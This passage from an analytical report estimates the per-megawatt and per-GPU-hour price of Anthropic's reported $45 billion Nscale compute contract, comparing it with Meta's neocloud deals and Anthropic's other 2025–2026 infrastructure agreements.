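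Aker's notice confirmed the site and the price, and Bloomberg's sources named Anthropic as the customer. The Norwegian news agency NTB linked the two reports the same evening, in an item Teknisk Ukeblad published as *Bloomberg*. That they described the same deal was a safe inference, because Nscale was unlikely to have signed two $45 billion contracts for the same site.

Anthropic declined to comment, according to Forkast. An Nscale spokesperson told the trade publication ITPro that the company could not confirm the details (*Reports*). By the next day, neither company had formally announced the deal, according to w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 45 billion AI compute deal with Nscale* (2026).

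| What was reported | On the record in August | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale signed a contract of about $45 billion for Monarch | Aker | Bloomberg, CNBC, Reuters |
| Anthropic is the customer | no one | Bloomberg, CNBC, Reuters |
| The contract covers about 460 megawatts | no one | Bloomberg, CNBC |
| Microsoft had walked away | no one; Microsoft declined to comment | Bloomberg, Semafor |
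| Google had been in talks | no one; Google did not respond | Semafor |

Nscale's prospectus gave firmer evidence in September. It put possible payments under four contracts at up to about $44.6 billion, depending on delivery and service availability, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026).

### One building instead of three

Anthropic's 460 megawatts are about a third of the 1.35 gigawatts Microsoft had considered. Anthropic also took over Microsoft's earliest delivery date, in late 2027. The other two buildings, which total about 890 megawatts, no longer had a publicly known customer.

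Bloomberg compared the 460 megawatts to the average consumption of about 345,000 American homes. The August reports do not make clear whether the figure covers the whole building or only the computing equipment. The April estimate by Daniel Shapiro, Nscale's head of power, suggests that it covers the whole building. But according to Measured AI, permit documents put the site's peak demand at about 1.8 gigawatts, or 600 megawatts per building. If so, Anthropic's 460 megawatts probably cover only the computing equipment, and cooling and other needs account for the remaining 140 megawatts.

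The higher figure would also leave fewer spare engines: 48 of the 288 at each building, compared with 108 under Shapiro's estimate.

### How the contract doubled Nscale's order book

Nscale was preparing to go public when it signed the August contract. Days earlier, the press had reported that it might raise up to $3 billion in a US listing, possibly in September. Nscale had told prospective investors that it had about $51 billion in contracted revenue.

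By early September, Nscale was giving investors a figure of about $103 billion, according to TNW. Anthropic's $45 billion accounts for most of the $52 billion increase. The other $7 billion or so must have come from other contracts or from a change in what the company counted.

Microsoft's exit from Monarch did not reduce Nscale's total contracted revenue, because the letter of intent had never counted toward it. Nscale's order book doubled that summer even though the company lost the prospective tenant of its largest project.

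The contract also made Nscale less dependent on Microsoft. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (November 2025) put Microsoft's commitments to Nscale at about $23 billion. By August 2026, Measured AI counted $46 billion, which would be about 90 percent of Nscale's order book at the time. In September, Microsoft and Anthropic would each have accounted for about 45 percent. A second large customer reduces the damage if either leaves, but lenders are likely to consider Anthropic a less secure tenant than Microsoft, which is older and very profitable.

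If Anthropic pays the $45 billion evenly, Nscale will receive $7.5 billion a year. Its most recent quarterly revenue was just over $100 million. Nscale has told investors its annual revenue could reach about $18.1 billion, a figure it presents as illustrative rather than as a forecast. Anthropic would provide about two-fifths of that, starting no earlier than late 2027.

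## The price per megawatt, compared with what Meta pays

Anthropic will pay Nscale about $16.3 million a year per megawatt, or roughly $5.80 per GPU-hour. Meta rents similar chips from two other neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nebius. They have published what Meta will pay but not how many megawatts it gets, so outsiders cannot work out its price per megawatt. Based on estimates of what Nscale's other customers (mainly Microsoft) pay, Anthropic seems to pay about a third more for the same generation of chips.

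### From $45 billion to a price per GPU-hour

Spread evenly over six years, $45 billion is $7.5 billion a year. For 460 megawatts, that is about $16.3 million per megawatt per year, or $98 million per megawatt over the whole term. Using the prospectus's maximum of $44.6 billion would lower these figures by less than 1 percent.

Calculating a price per GPU-hour also requires the number of GPUs, which neither company has published. Microsoft's letter of intent for the same site implies 3.1 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, Anthropic would get about 147,000 GPUs. If they ran nonstop, they would provide about 1.29 billion GPU-hours a year, at about $5.80 each.

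This estimate assumes that Nscale will build for Anthropic much as it planned to build for Microsoft, and that the rent includes electricity. If Anthropic pays for the gas separately, its real cost is higher.

The $5.80 covers each hour the GPUs are available, whether or not Anthropic uses them. If they are busy 80 percent of the time, each hour of actual work costs about $7.30. Gradual delivery should affect the cost less, if each portion of the capacity runs for a full six years from the day Anthropic accepts it.

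The largest uncertainty is what the megawatts measure, which Nscale has not reported consistently at other sites. In October 2025 it described its Texas campus as about 240 megawatts. It later announced about 275 megawatts "of IT load", meaning the computing equipment alone, and by then the plan included some Vera Rubin systems. *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) gives 200 megawatts.

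At Monarch, the 1.35 gigawatts in Microsoft's letter and Anthropic's 460 megawatts could each refer to total power, including cooling, or only to power for the computing equipment. The table shows the four combinations, assuming that cooling takes 30 percent of the site's power, as Nscale's head of power has said.

| 1.35 gigawatts covers | 460 megawatts covers | Kilowatts per GPU, on the 460-megawatt basis | GPUs for Anthropic | Price per GPU-hour |
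|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole site | whole site | 3.1 | 147,000 | $5.80 |
| computing equipment | computing equipment | 3.1 | 147,000 | $5.80 |
| whole site | computing equipment | 2.2 | 209,000 | $4.10 |
| computing equipment | whole site | 4.5 | 103,000 | $8.35 |

The price per megawatt depends on what both figures count, but the price per GPU-hour does not, as long as they count the same thing. If the 460 megawatts cover only the computing equipment and the building draws a total of 600 megawatts, as the permit documents suggest, Anthropic is paying about $12.5 million a year for each megawatt the site uses.

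### Checking the number of GPUs

Nscale's contract totals rose sharply when Anthropic signed, and the size of the increase shows which rows of the table are plausible.

| Active and contracted | Before the deal | August 31, 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract value | $51 billion | $103.4 billion | $52.4 billion |
| Capacity | 831 megawatts | 1,370 megawatts | 539 megawatts |
| GPUs | 289,000 | 461,000 | 172,000 |

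The earlier totals come from The Next Web. The later ones come from the prospectus, as EconoTimes and Deutscher reported them.

The added capacity works out at 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, the same as in Microsoft's letter. Anthropic accounts for 460 of the 539 megawatts. If it is getting 147,000 GPUs, about 25,000 GPUs and 79 megawatts remain for other new customers, which is also about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU.

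Neither mixed case fits the figures well. Nscale's total rose by only 172,000 GPUs, so Anthropic cannot be getting 209,000 unless Nscale removed other orders from its count in the same weeks. If Anthropic were getting only 103,000, the other new customers would have about 69,000 GPUs in 79 megawatts, or 1.1 kilowatts each, which is half of what even the previous generation of GPUs needs.

An order from Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots, complicates the check. The day before the Anthropic news, Figure committed to renting up to 100,000 GPUs, according to Deutscher. If Nscale had counted all of them in the increase, only 72,000 would remain for Anthropic, at an implausible 6.4 kilowatts each. Nscale probably counted only a firm part of Figure's order, perhaps about 25,000 GPUs.

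Two other figures support the estimate of 3.1 kilowatts. Nscale (2026) announced more than 66,000 Rubin GPUs for Microsoft in Portugal, alongside a new 200-megawatt building. If the GPUs fill the building, each uses about 3.0 kilowatts. Before the Anthropic deal, Nscale reported a total of 831 megawatts for 194,000 Vera Rubin GPUs and 95,000 others. If the Vera Rubin GPUs need 3.1 kilowatts each and the others need 2.3, like those originally planned for Texas, the total would be about 820 megawatts.

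The estimate of 147,000 GPUs is therefore fairly reliable. Even if the whole increase of 172,000 GPUs went to Anthropic, the price would still be about $5 per GPU-hour. The totals cannot show whether Nscale's megawatts include cooling, because the calculation gives the same result either way.

### What Meta has agreed to pay

Meta signed its first large order with CoreWeave in September 2025, for about $14.2 billion through December 2031. The companies signed the second, for about $21 billion, on March 31, 2026, and announced it on April 9.

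CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows that the $21 billion combines two purchases. Meta bought new capacity until December 20, 2032, and exercised an option under an earlier order for extra capacity until April 10, 2032. Meta must pay for both, provided that CoreWeave delivers the capacity and keeps it available.

The filing does not give the number of megawatts or GPUs. CoreWeave (2026) says only that the capacity will span several locations and include some of the first Vera Rubin systems, so some of the $21 billion may pay for older chips. The service starts in 2027 and is for inference, or running finished models, according to TNW's *Meta commits another $21 billion to CoreWeave* (2026). StorageNewsletter puts Meta's total commitment to CoreWeave at about $35.2 billion.

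Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, announced a five-year contract with Meta worth about $3 billion in November 2025 and a much larger one in March 2026. In the second, Meta placed a firm order for $12 billion of dedicated capacity, with Vera Rubin chips, from early 2027. The $27 billion reported in headlines also includes up to $15 billion of capacity that Nebius plans to offer to other customers, and Meta has agreed to buy what they do not take.

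The last column of the table is an estimate of how many megawatts each contract would buy at Anthropic's price of $16.3 million per megawatt a year. The companies disclosed the values and terms of the Meta contracts, but the size of Anthropic's capacity comes from press reports.

| Contract | Value | Term | Chips | Start | Published capacity | Megawatts at Anthropic's price (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
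| Meta and CoreWeave, September 2025 | $14.2 billion | to December 2031 | GB300 | not published | none | 145, over six years |
| Meta and Nebius, November 2025 | $3 billion | five years | not published | early 2026 | none | 37 |
| Meta and CoreWeave, March 2026 | $21 billion | to December 2032 | partly Vera Rubin | 2027 | none | 215, over six years |
| Meta and Nebius, March 2026 | $12 billion, plus up to $15 billion | five years | Vera Rubin | early 2027 | none | 147, for the firm part |
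| Anthropic and Nscale, August 2026 | up to $44.6 billion | six years | Vera Rubin | late 2027 | about 460 megawatts | 460 |

Anthropic's contract is worth about twice as much as Meta's second CoreWeave order, but it may also cover twice as much computing, so the total values alone don't establish which company got the better price.

Whether Meta pays less per megawatt than Anthropic depends on how much capacity CoreWeave is providing for Meta's $21 billion. As the last column shows, Meta is paying less if it gets more than about 215 megawatts. If the capacity comes into service gradually and Meta has it for an average of five and a half years, that threshold rises to about 234 megawatts.

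### What Nscale's other customers pay

Nscale's totals allow an estimate of what its other customers pay. Microsoft is by far the largest of them, with contracts worth up to about $43.8 billion (the difference between two figures in Rijo). Microsoft is a reasonable stand-in for Meta because both are large and profitable and signed for Vera Rubin chips in the spring of 2026.

Nscale has told investors it could earn $18.1 billion a year. About $10.6 billion of that would come from customers other than Anthropic, in return for about 910 megawatts and 314,000 GPUs. The other customers therefore pay about $11.6 million per megawatt per year, or $3.85 per GPU-hour. Anthropic pays 40 percent more per megawatt and 50 percent more per GPU-hour.

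Part of this gap is because some of the other customers' GPUs are older and cheaper. Microsoft's first Narvik contract is for $6.2 billion over five years. If it covers the 52,000 GB300 GPUs planned there, Microsoft pays about $2.70 per GPU-hour. The reported $14 billion for Texas and Portugal works out to almost the same price, assuming it also covers five years.

If Nscale's 95,000 older GPUs each earn $2.75 an hour, they would bring in about $2.3 billion a year, leaving $8.3 billion for the other 219,000. If those are all Vera Rubin GPUs, each would earn about $4.30 an hour. Anthropic's $5.80 is about a third more.

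That estimate is rough because Nscale calls its $18.1 billion figure illustrative, and its contracts may include different services or start at different prices. But small errors would not close a gap this large. Anthropic probably pays more than Microsoft for similar chips from the same supplier, and it would be surprising if Meta, with its stronger finances, paid as much.

### What chips cost in 2026 without the wait

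Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs at the Colossus 1 data center near Memphis, according to CIO&Leader's *Anthropic leases Musk’s Colossus Data Center for over US $40 Billion*. That capacity was already running, and the price works out to $50 million per megawatt per year, three times the Nscale price.

The difference is much smaller per GPU-hour, about $7.80 against $5.80, because Colossus 1 has more than twice as many GPUs per megawatt. Anthropic is paying SpaceX a third more per GPU for older chips. According to other accounts, the same payments also cover capacity at a second SpaceX site, Colossus 2. If so, the SpaceX price is below $7.80.

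The chip research firm SemiAnalysis credits SpaceX with creating a new market for large blocks of computing available on demand, with "a huge pricing premium". It estimates that a couple of hundred megawatts can earn more than $10 billion a year. That is again about $50 million per megawatt, but it is weak confirmation because SemiAnalysis may have based its estimate on the SpaceX contract. SemiAnalysis expects Meta to start selling computing this way too, possibly to Anthropic.

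Anthropic's price of $5.80 at Monarch is between the roughly $4.30 for Nscale's other Vera Rubin customers and the up to $7.80 for older chips available immediately. It looks expensive for a long contract that starts in late 2027, but not out of line with what Anthropic was paying elsewhere.

### What could explain the difference

Anthropic is renting newer chips, which explains much of the gap between its price and those in 2025 contracts, including Meta's first order from CoreWeave. A Vera Rubin GPU costs more to rent but does more work. In Nvidia's advertised best case for its own product, Vera Rubin produces up to ten times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per megawatt as the GB200 system, which came out before the GB300. If Vera Rubin produced only three times as much per megawatt as the GB300s at Narvik, Anthropic would still pay about half as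 much per token as Microsoft does there, even though its price per megawatt is nearly 60 percent higher.

Newer chips cannot explain why Anthropic seems to pay more than other customers who are also getting Vera Rubin, or a price gap with Meta's March 2026 Nebius contract.

Differences in electricity prices have little effect on the price per megawatt, even though the power plant is a prominent part of the project. A megawatt used nonstop for a year is 8.76 million kilowatt-hours, so even a large difference of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would add $438,000, less than 3 percent of Anthropic's annual rent per megawatt. The cost of building the plant could matter more, especially if Nscale wants to recover it within six years. A supplier connected to the grid can avoid much of that investment.

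Anthropic's longer contract should make its price lower than Microsoft's. A supplier that borrows $10 billion at 9 percent must repay about $2.57 billion a year over five years, but only $2.23 billion a year over six. The extra year should therefore allow Nscale to charge up to 13 percent less per year. Contract length makes little difference to the comparison with Meta's second CoreWeave order, which also runs for about six years.

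**The start date** probably also favors Anthropic on price. Customers pay extra for chips they can use immediately, as the SpaceX price shows, while Anthropic must wait until late 2027. Its lease will then run until late 2033, when Vera Rubin will be several generations old. Meta's 2026 contracts start months earlier, so Meta will have the chips for longer while they are new.

**Advance payments** can lower the price because the supplier then borrows less. CoreWeave's customers pay partly in advance, according to *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Suppose Meta paid 20 percent of its $21 billion at the start and CoreWeave credited the money evenly against its bills over six years. CoreWeave would receive $4.2 billion an average of three years early, which at 9 percent interest is worth about $1.1 billion, or 5 percent of the contract. The actual size of Meta's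 advance payments is not public.

Options can distort a comparison when the price includes them but the capacity does not, or the reverse. Dividing Nebius's $27 billion by the capacity of Meta's dedicated order alone would give more than double the right price. The option in Meta's CoreWeave contract is less of a problem because Meta has already exercised it. Nscale's $44.6 billion is also a maximum, but it falls if Nscale delivers less capacity, so the price per megawatt should change little.

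**The customer's credit** is a more serious explanation. Lenders may charge Nscale more for a loan that depends on Anthropic's rent than for one that depends on Microsoft's. According to the research group Epoch AI, Broadcom, the chip supplier, has promised support to the lenders in a separate $34.5 billion financing of chips for Anthropic. This suggests the lenders wanted more security than Anthropic's promise to pay.

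Higher interest alone would not account for the gap. If Nscale borrowed about $24 billion, a third of Monarch's planned cost, for six years, each additional percentage point of interest would cost about $160 million a year, or 2 percent of Anthropic's rent. Anthropic seems to pay about $1.9 billion a year more than it would at the other customers' price, so interest would have to rise by more than ten percentage points to account for the difference. Credit could still matter if lenders offered Nscale smaller loans and it had to use more of its shareholders' money, on which investors expect higher returns.

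**Underpricing by Meta's suppliers** could also widen any gap between what Anthropic and Meta pay. In its latest quarter, CoreWeave had $2,575 million in revenue and an operating loss of $49 million, before $640 million in interest, as Cape Fear Advisors calculated from its accounts. It would have needed about 27 percent more revenue to cover both the loss and the interest. CoreWeave is growing fast and spends money on sites that don't earn anything yet, so its existing contracts may be more profitable than its overall results. Still, a neocloud may need to charge well above CoreWeave's price to make a profit, and Nscale was about to seek money from public investors.

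Scarcity fits the timing best. Meta signed in March 2026, and Microsoft took its additional Vera Rubin GPUs from Nscale in April and May. Anthropic signed in August, when it was already short of computing power and paying SpaceX's high price for more. Capelouto described the competition for computing at that time as a "feeding frenzy". Microsoft and Google turned Monarch down, but both had other sources of chips, so their decisions do not rule out scarcity.

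The public figures make some of these explanations unlikely. Electricity is too small a cost to explain the difference, and a longer contract and a later start should have made Monarch cheaper for Anthropic. The remaining explanations are scarcity, Anthropic's weaker credit, and the cost and risk of building an off-grid site. The figures can't separate these because Anthropic differs from Nscale's earlier customers in all three ways. A new Vera Rubin contract for Microsoft or Meta, with its capacity published, would help. A price close to $5.80 per GPU-hour in late 2026 would probably mean the market had become more expensive for everyone, while a price still near $4.30 would make Anthropic's credit or the site the more likely reason.

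## Anthropic's other computing deals, October 2025 to September 2026

The August contract was one of at least thirteen large computing deals that Anthropic made in about eleven months. The table lists them in order. Capacity marked "IT" covers only the computing equipment. It is unclear whether the other capacity figures include cooling.

| Announced or reported | Supplier | Chips | Capacity | Value | Term | First capacity |
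|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Google | up to one million of Google's TPUs | well over 1 gigawatt | tens of billions of dollars | not published | 2026 |
| November 2025 | Fluidstack, Texas and New York | not published | not published | $50 billion | not published | not published |
| November 2025 | Microsoft | Nvidia, including Vera Rubin | up to 1 gigawatt | $30 billion | not published | not published |
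| April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | TPUs | 3.5 to 5 gigawatts | not published | not published | 2027 |
| April 2026 | CoreWeave | several Nvidia types | not published | $6.8 billion | several years | late 2026 |
| April 2026 | Amazon | Amazon's Trainium | up to 5 gigawatts | over $100 billion | ten years | first half of 2026 |
| May 2026 | SpaceX, Tennessee | over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs | over 300 megawatts | $1.25 billion a month | to May 2029 | May 2026 |
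| July 2026 | TeraWulf, Kentucky | Anthropic's own | 401 megawatts IT | about $19 billion | 20 years | second half of 2027 |
| July 2026 | AMD | AMD MI450 | up to 2 gigawatts | not published | not published | first half of 2027 |
| August 2026 | Riot Platforms, Texas | the tenant's own | 191 megawatts IT | $9.1 billion | 20 years | December 2027 |
| by August 2026 | Volta, Norway | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 133 megawatts (121 IT) | $10 billion | six years | end of 2026 |
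| August 2026 | Nscale, West Virginia | Nvidia Vera Rubin | about 460 megawatts | $45 billion | six years | late 2027 |
| about September 1, 2026 | Lambda, Texas | Nvidia | about 350 megawatts | $35 billion | not published | not published |

Most of these figures come from Anthropic or its suppliers, but those for CoreWeave and Lambda come from press reports. Riot calls its tenant only a "leading frontier AI lab", but Bloomberg identified the tenant as Anthropic, according to The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026).

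The listed deals add up to about $350 billion, excluding the AMD deal and the two Google deals, which have no exact published value. In early September the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, which also published 李's article, put Anthropic's total for the eleven months at $517 billion. Nscale would receive about 9 percent of the $517 billion but provide only about 3 percent of the roughly 15 gigawatts in the table.

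Much of that difference arises because the largest capacity figures are upper limits. Amazon is to supply "up to" 5 gigawatts, while the $100 billion is a minimum. If Anthropic paid only $100 billion for all 5 gigawatts over the full ten years, the price would be about $2 million per megawatt a year, an eighth of Nscale's. Amazon's own chips are cheaper than Nvidia's, but surely not by that much. Anthropic will probably either pay Amazon far more than $100 billion or use much less than 5 gigawatts for most of the decade.

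### Cloud services from Anthropic's investors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and rent it computing power in their own clouds. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, on top of an earlier $8 billion, according to Anthropic. Amazon has also arranged a credit facility that becomes available as it delivers computing capacity, according to Amazon's quarterly report, cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. Some of the money Anthropic pays Amazon therefore comes from Amazon.

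Anthropic uses about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and calls Amazon its main cloud provider and training partner. The April agreement also covers later generations of the chip, up to Trainium4. More than 100,000 of Amazon's cloud customers use Claude, so Amazon is also a sales channel for Anthropic.

Google supplies its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Anthropic announced the first of the two Google deals in October 2025. Thomas Kurian, Google's cloud chief, attributed the order to the value for money that Anthropic's teams had seen in TPUs over several years. The second deal, in April 2026, adds Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips. Anthropic called it its most significant computing commitment to date and initially gave its size as "multiple gigawatts". A month later it gave the size as 5 gigawatts, while Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s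 Infrastructure Commitments So Far* (2026) put it at about 3.5. Anthropic's prospectus later showed firm commitments to Google of at least $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service (Anthropic, 2025). The capacity runs on Nvidia chips. In return, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion.

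These three suppliers can pay for their own data centers and already run many of them, so their capacity is more certain than that of a young neocloud. But they also compete with Anthropic. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from the computing it orders.

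### Complete service from neoclouds

Nscale rents installed Nvidia chips to Anthropic, as do the other neoclouds on the list, CoreWeave, Volta and Lambda. None of the four is known to have invested in Anthropic.

CoreWeave signed first, on April 10, 2026. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said Anthropic would use a "variety" of Nvidia chips in American data centers, according to SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave inks multiyear cloud deal with Anthropic* (2026). CoreWeave did not publish a price. The reported price of $6.8 billion does not appear in any of its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

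Volta is even younger than Nscale. It was founded in early 2026 and will put its chips in a former bitcoin-mining site in Tydal, Norway, owned by the mining company Bitdeer, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta*. Two of the site's four halls are due by the end of 2026 and the others by the end of March 2027. About $500 million of construction spending remained when Volta announced the contract, and Bitdeer may be able to end the project agreement if Volta misses its milestones, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic’s Reported $10B Volta AI Deal in Norway*.

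Volta's contract is the closest match to Nscale's, with the same customer, chip generation and length. Anthropic will pay Volta about $13.8 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment, at least 15 percent less than it pays Nscale, and will get the chips sooner. Anthropic's weaker credit cannot explain the gap, because Volta's lenders rely on the same tenant. Scarcity is also a poor explanation if, as seems likely, Anthropic signed the two contracts within weeks of each other. The cost and risk of Monarch's off-grid power plant therefore seem to explain more of Nscale's high price than the comparison with Microsoft suggested, though the Volta figures are rounded.

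The Lambda deal involves four companies. Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that now develops data centers, is building the site in Nueces County, Texas. Nvidia leases the building for 15 years and buys the chips, Lambda installs and runs them, and Anthropic pays Lambda for the computing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Signs USD 35 Bn Computing Deal with Nvidia* (2026). Hut 8 has announced a $9.8 billion lease for 352 megawatts of IT capacity there but has not named the tenant, according to w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda*.

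If the report is right, Nvidia's credit makes the Texas building easier to finance. But Lambda still needs the right to use the building. By November 2026 Lambda had missed a deadline for its lease, and Anthropic could end the $34.9 billion contract, according to Patience.

Nscale does more of the work itself than Volta or Lambda, including generating the electricity. This gives Nscale more control over the schedule, but problems in more parts of the project could cause delays.

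### SpaceX's spare chips

In May 2026, SpaceX began selling Anthropic much the same service that neoclouds sell, though it is mainly a rocket company and also develops the Grok AI models. Anthropic took all of the Colossus 1 data center and expected to have its chips within a month.

SpaceX had chips to spare partly because Colossus 1 had worked poorly for training. Its GPUs did only about 11 percent of the arithmetic they were theoretically capable of, Converge Digest reported, and Grok's developers moved some training to newer hardware. The chips could still be useful to Anthropic for answering customers' requests, because that work can often be split into separate jobs that need fewer GPUs working together.

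The original rent of $1.25 billion a month adds up to about $45 billion by May 2029, nearly the same as the August contract but in half the time. According to the passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), the deal also covers some capacity at Colossus 2, and either side can end it on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could accept those terms because the chips were already running, but Nscale could not finance a new building on them, because a bank would not lend for six years against a tenant who could leave in three months.

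Anthropic later rented much more from SpaceX. Agreements made between May and October 2026 gave it access to up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, according to Forlini. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Amended* that the agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

### Buildings for Anthropic's own chips

In July and August 2026 Anthropic also rented data centers that came without chips. TeraWulf (2026) announced a 20-year lease at Hawesville, Kentucky. TeraWulf expects to open the first part of the data center in the second half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028, according to Techzine's *TeraWulf signs AI mega-deal with Anthropic*. The building and site will cost TeraWulf $3.5–4.0 billion, and Anthropic will pay about $10 billion for the servers, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*.

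Riot's lease in Rockdale, Texas, seems to be the same kind of deal, since the rent per megawatt is almost identical and far too low to include chips. Riot plans to deliver 96 megawatts in December 2027 and the rest by June 2028. The tenant can extend the lease twice, by five years each time, which would raise the lease's value to about $16.1 billion, according to Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease*.

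The rent on a lease like this is low compared with the price of the August contract, but Anthropic must also pay for the chips. At Hawesville the rent averages $950 million a year. If Anthropic borrowed the $10 billion for servers at 9 percent over six years, it would repay about $2.2 billion a year. The total of about $3.2 billion a year, before electricity and staff, is roughly half of what Nscale would charge for 401 megawatts. The $10 billion may be too low, since at the rate Nscale has budgeted for chips at Monarch, a site this size would need about $14 billion. Even then, Anthropic would probably save about a third compared with Nscale's price.

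Anthropic takes on more risk in exchange. It has to finance the servers, and it bears the loss if they break down or become obsolete. It also owes rent for 20 years, long enough to replace the chips three times. Under the August contract, by contrast, it can give up both the building and the chips after six years.

"Anthropic's own chips" may also belong to someone else. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). In the roughly $35 billion financing that Broadcom supports, a separate company buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors found in other companies' filings that Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of the leasing company's debt. Converge Digest describes the chips as a separate Broadcom design,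 but the filings are probably the better source.

Many of these chips may go to the sites that Fluidstack is developing for Anthropic in Texas and New York under their $50 billion program of November 2025. In a related project in Louisiana, Hut 8 supplies 245 megawatts of IT capacity and Fluidstack runs the computers, according to Asianet Newsable.

On August 10, the day Riot announced its lease, Anthropic also agreed to create a company called Theseus Infrastructure with the investment firm Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. According to Macquarie (2026), Macquarie's funds and GIC will own Theseus, which will build data centers and lease them to Anthropic. The partners did not announce any sites or amounts.

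Anthropic calls this approach Anthropic Direct. The company reserves buildings early and orders the chips later, when its needs are "more certain", according to Cape Fear Advisors. At Monarch, by contrast, Anthropic committed to Vera Rubin chips more than a year before the building was due to open.

The AMD agreement of July 22 covers chips but doesn't name the buildings that will house them. According to AMD, Anthropic is to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of the chips, and AMD may invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The chips would cost many times more than that investment, which some articles, including Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026), mistakenly list as a $5 billion server purchase.

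### Why Anthropic bought so much

Anthropic says it made these deals mainly because demand for Claude grew faster than it could add computing power. Its annualized revenue (the current rate of sales projected over a year) passed $30 billion in April 2026, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic also says the number of business customers spending more than $1 million a year doubled to over 1,000 in less than two months. Data centers usually take a year or more to build, so Anthropic could not have met this demand by ordering new ones after it noticed the growth.

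Anthropic acknowledged that the growth had put "inevitable strain" on its systems and made Claude less reliable at peak hours. Developers faced what Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) called "aggressive rate caps", and a move toward charging by use. When the SpaceX deal eased the strain in May, Anthropic doubled the amount that most paying subscribers could use its coding tool, Claude Code, in any five-hour period. It also stopped lowering individual subscribers' limits at busy times.

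Outside evidence also points to a shortage, which matters because a company about to sell shares has reason to describe its problems as too much demand. In a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum, 62 percent of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the past 30 days. The figure was 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Google's Gemini, according to Patience. Some of these companies had used up the allowance they paid for, so the survey probably overstates the shortage. But that applies to all three products, and Claude's figure was still much higher than the others.

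Anthropic's spending is stronger evidence. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing, although it cost "significantly more" than capacity under its longer contracts, according to Cape Fear Advisors. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by $5.4 billion that quarter, less than the $6.8 billion increase in the second quarter. The slowdown could mean that demand was cooling, or that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers.

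A second reason is to avoid depending on one supplier or one type of chip. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said in the AMD announcement that using different hardware lets the company run each job on the chips that suit it best. According to Forlini, Anthropic has spent years developing software that distributes work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Converge Digest describes a rough division in which Amazon's chips do much of the training, Google's do both training and inference, and Nvidia's handle surges in demand and serve businesses.

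Monarch fits this strategy because it adds Nvidia chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not control. It offers Anthropic less protection from problems at Nvidia. If Vera Rubin chips arrive late, deliveries from Microsoft, Volta and Nscale could all be delayed at once.

The research firm IDC (2026) argued that Anthropic's choice of Nvidia GPUs for the SpaceX deal, its "largest new capacity agreement", weakened the case that Amazon's and Google's chips were close to displacing them. But Amazon and Google had each promised Anthropic gigawatts of capacity a few weeks earlier, while SpaceX promised about 300 megawatts. A simpler explanation is that SpaceX's GPUs were available that month. IDC was more convincing on the neoclouds, because in May none of them could offer Anthropic such a large block of working chips in one place, and the larger blocks it ordered from them in August had not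 yet been built.

Observers also link the deals to Anthropic's stock market listing. The company filed its prospectus confidentially in June 2026 and made seven of the deals, including Theseus, between early July and early September. Channel Insider wrote that securing dedicated capacity cleared the way for the listing. Investors would be more likely to believe forecasts of fast growth if Anthropic had reserved the computing power to support that growth.

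But large commitments can also put investors off. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that AI developers preparing to list want to show high future profits and little debt, which favors leasing over building. The listing may therefore do more to explain why Anthropic leases capacity than why it has signed so many deals. Anthropic has not cited the listing as a reason for buying capacity, and the shortage alone would have pushed the company to sign quickly.

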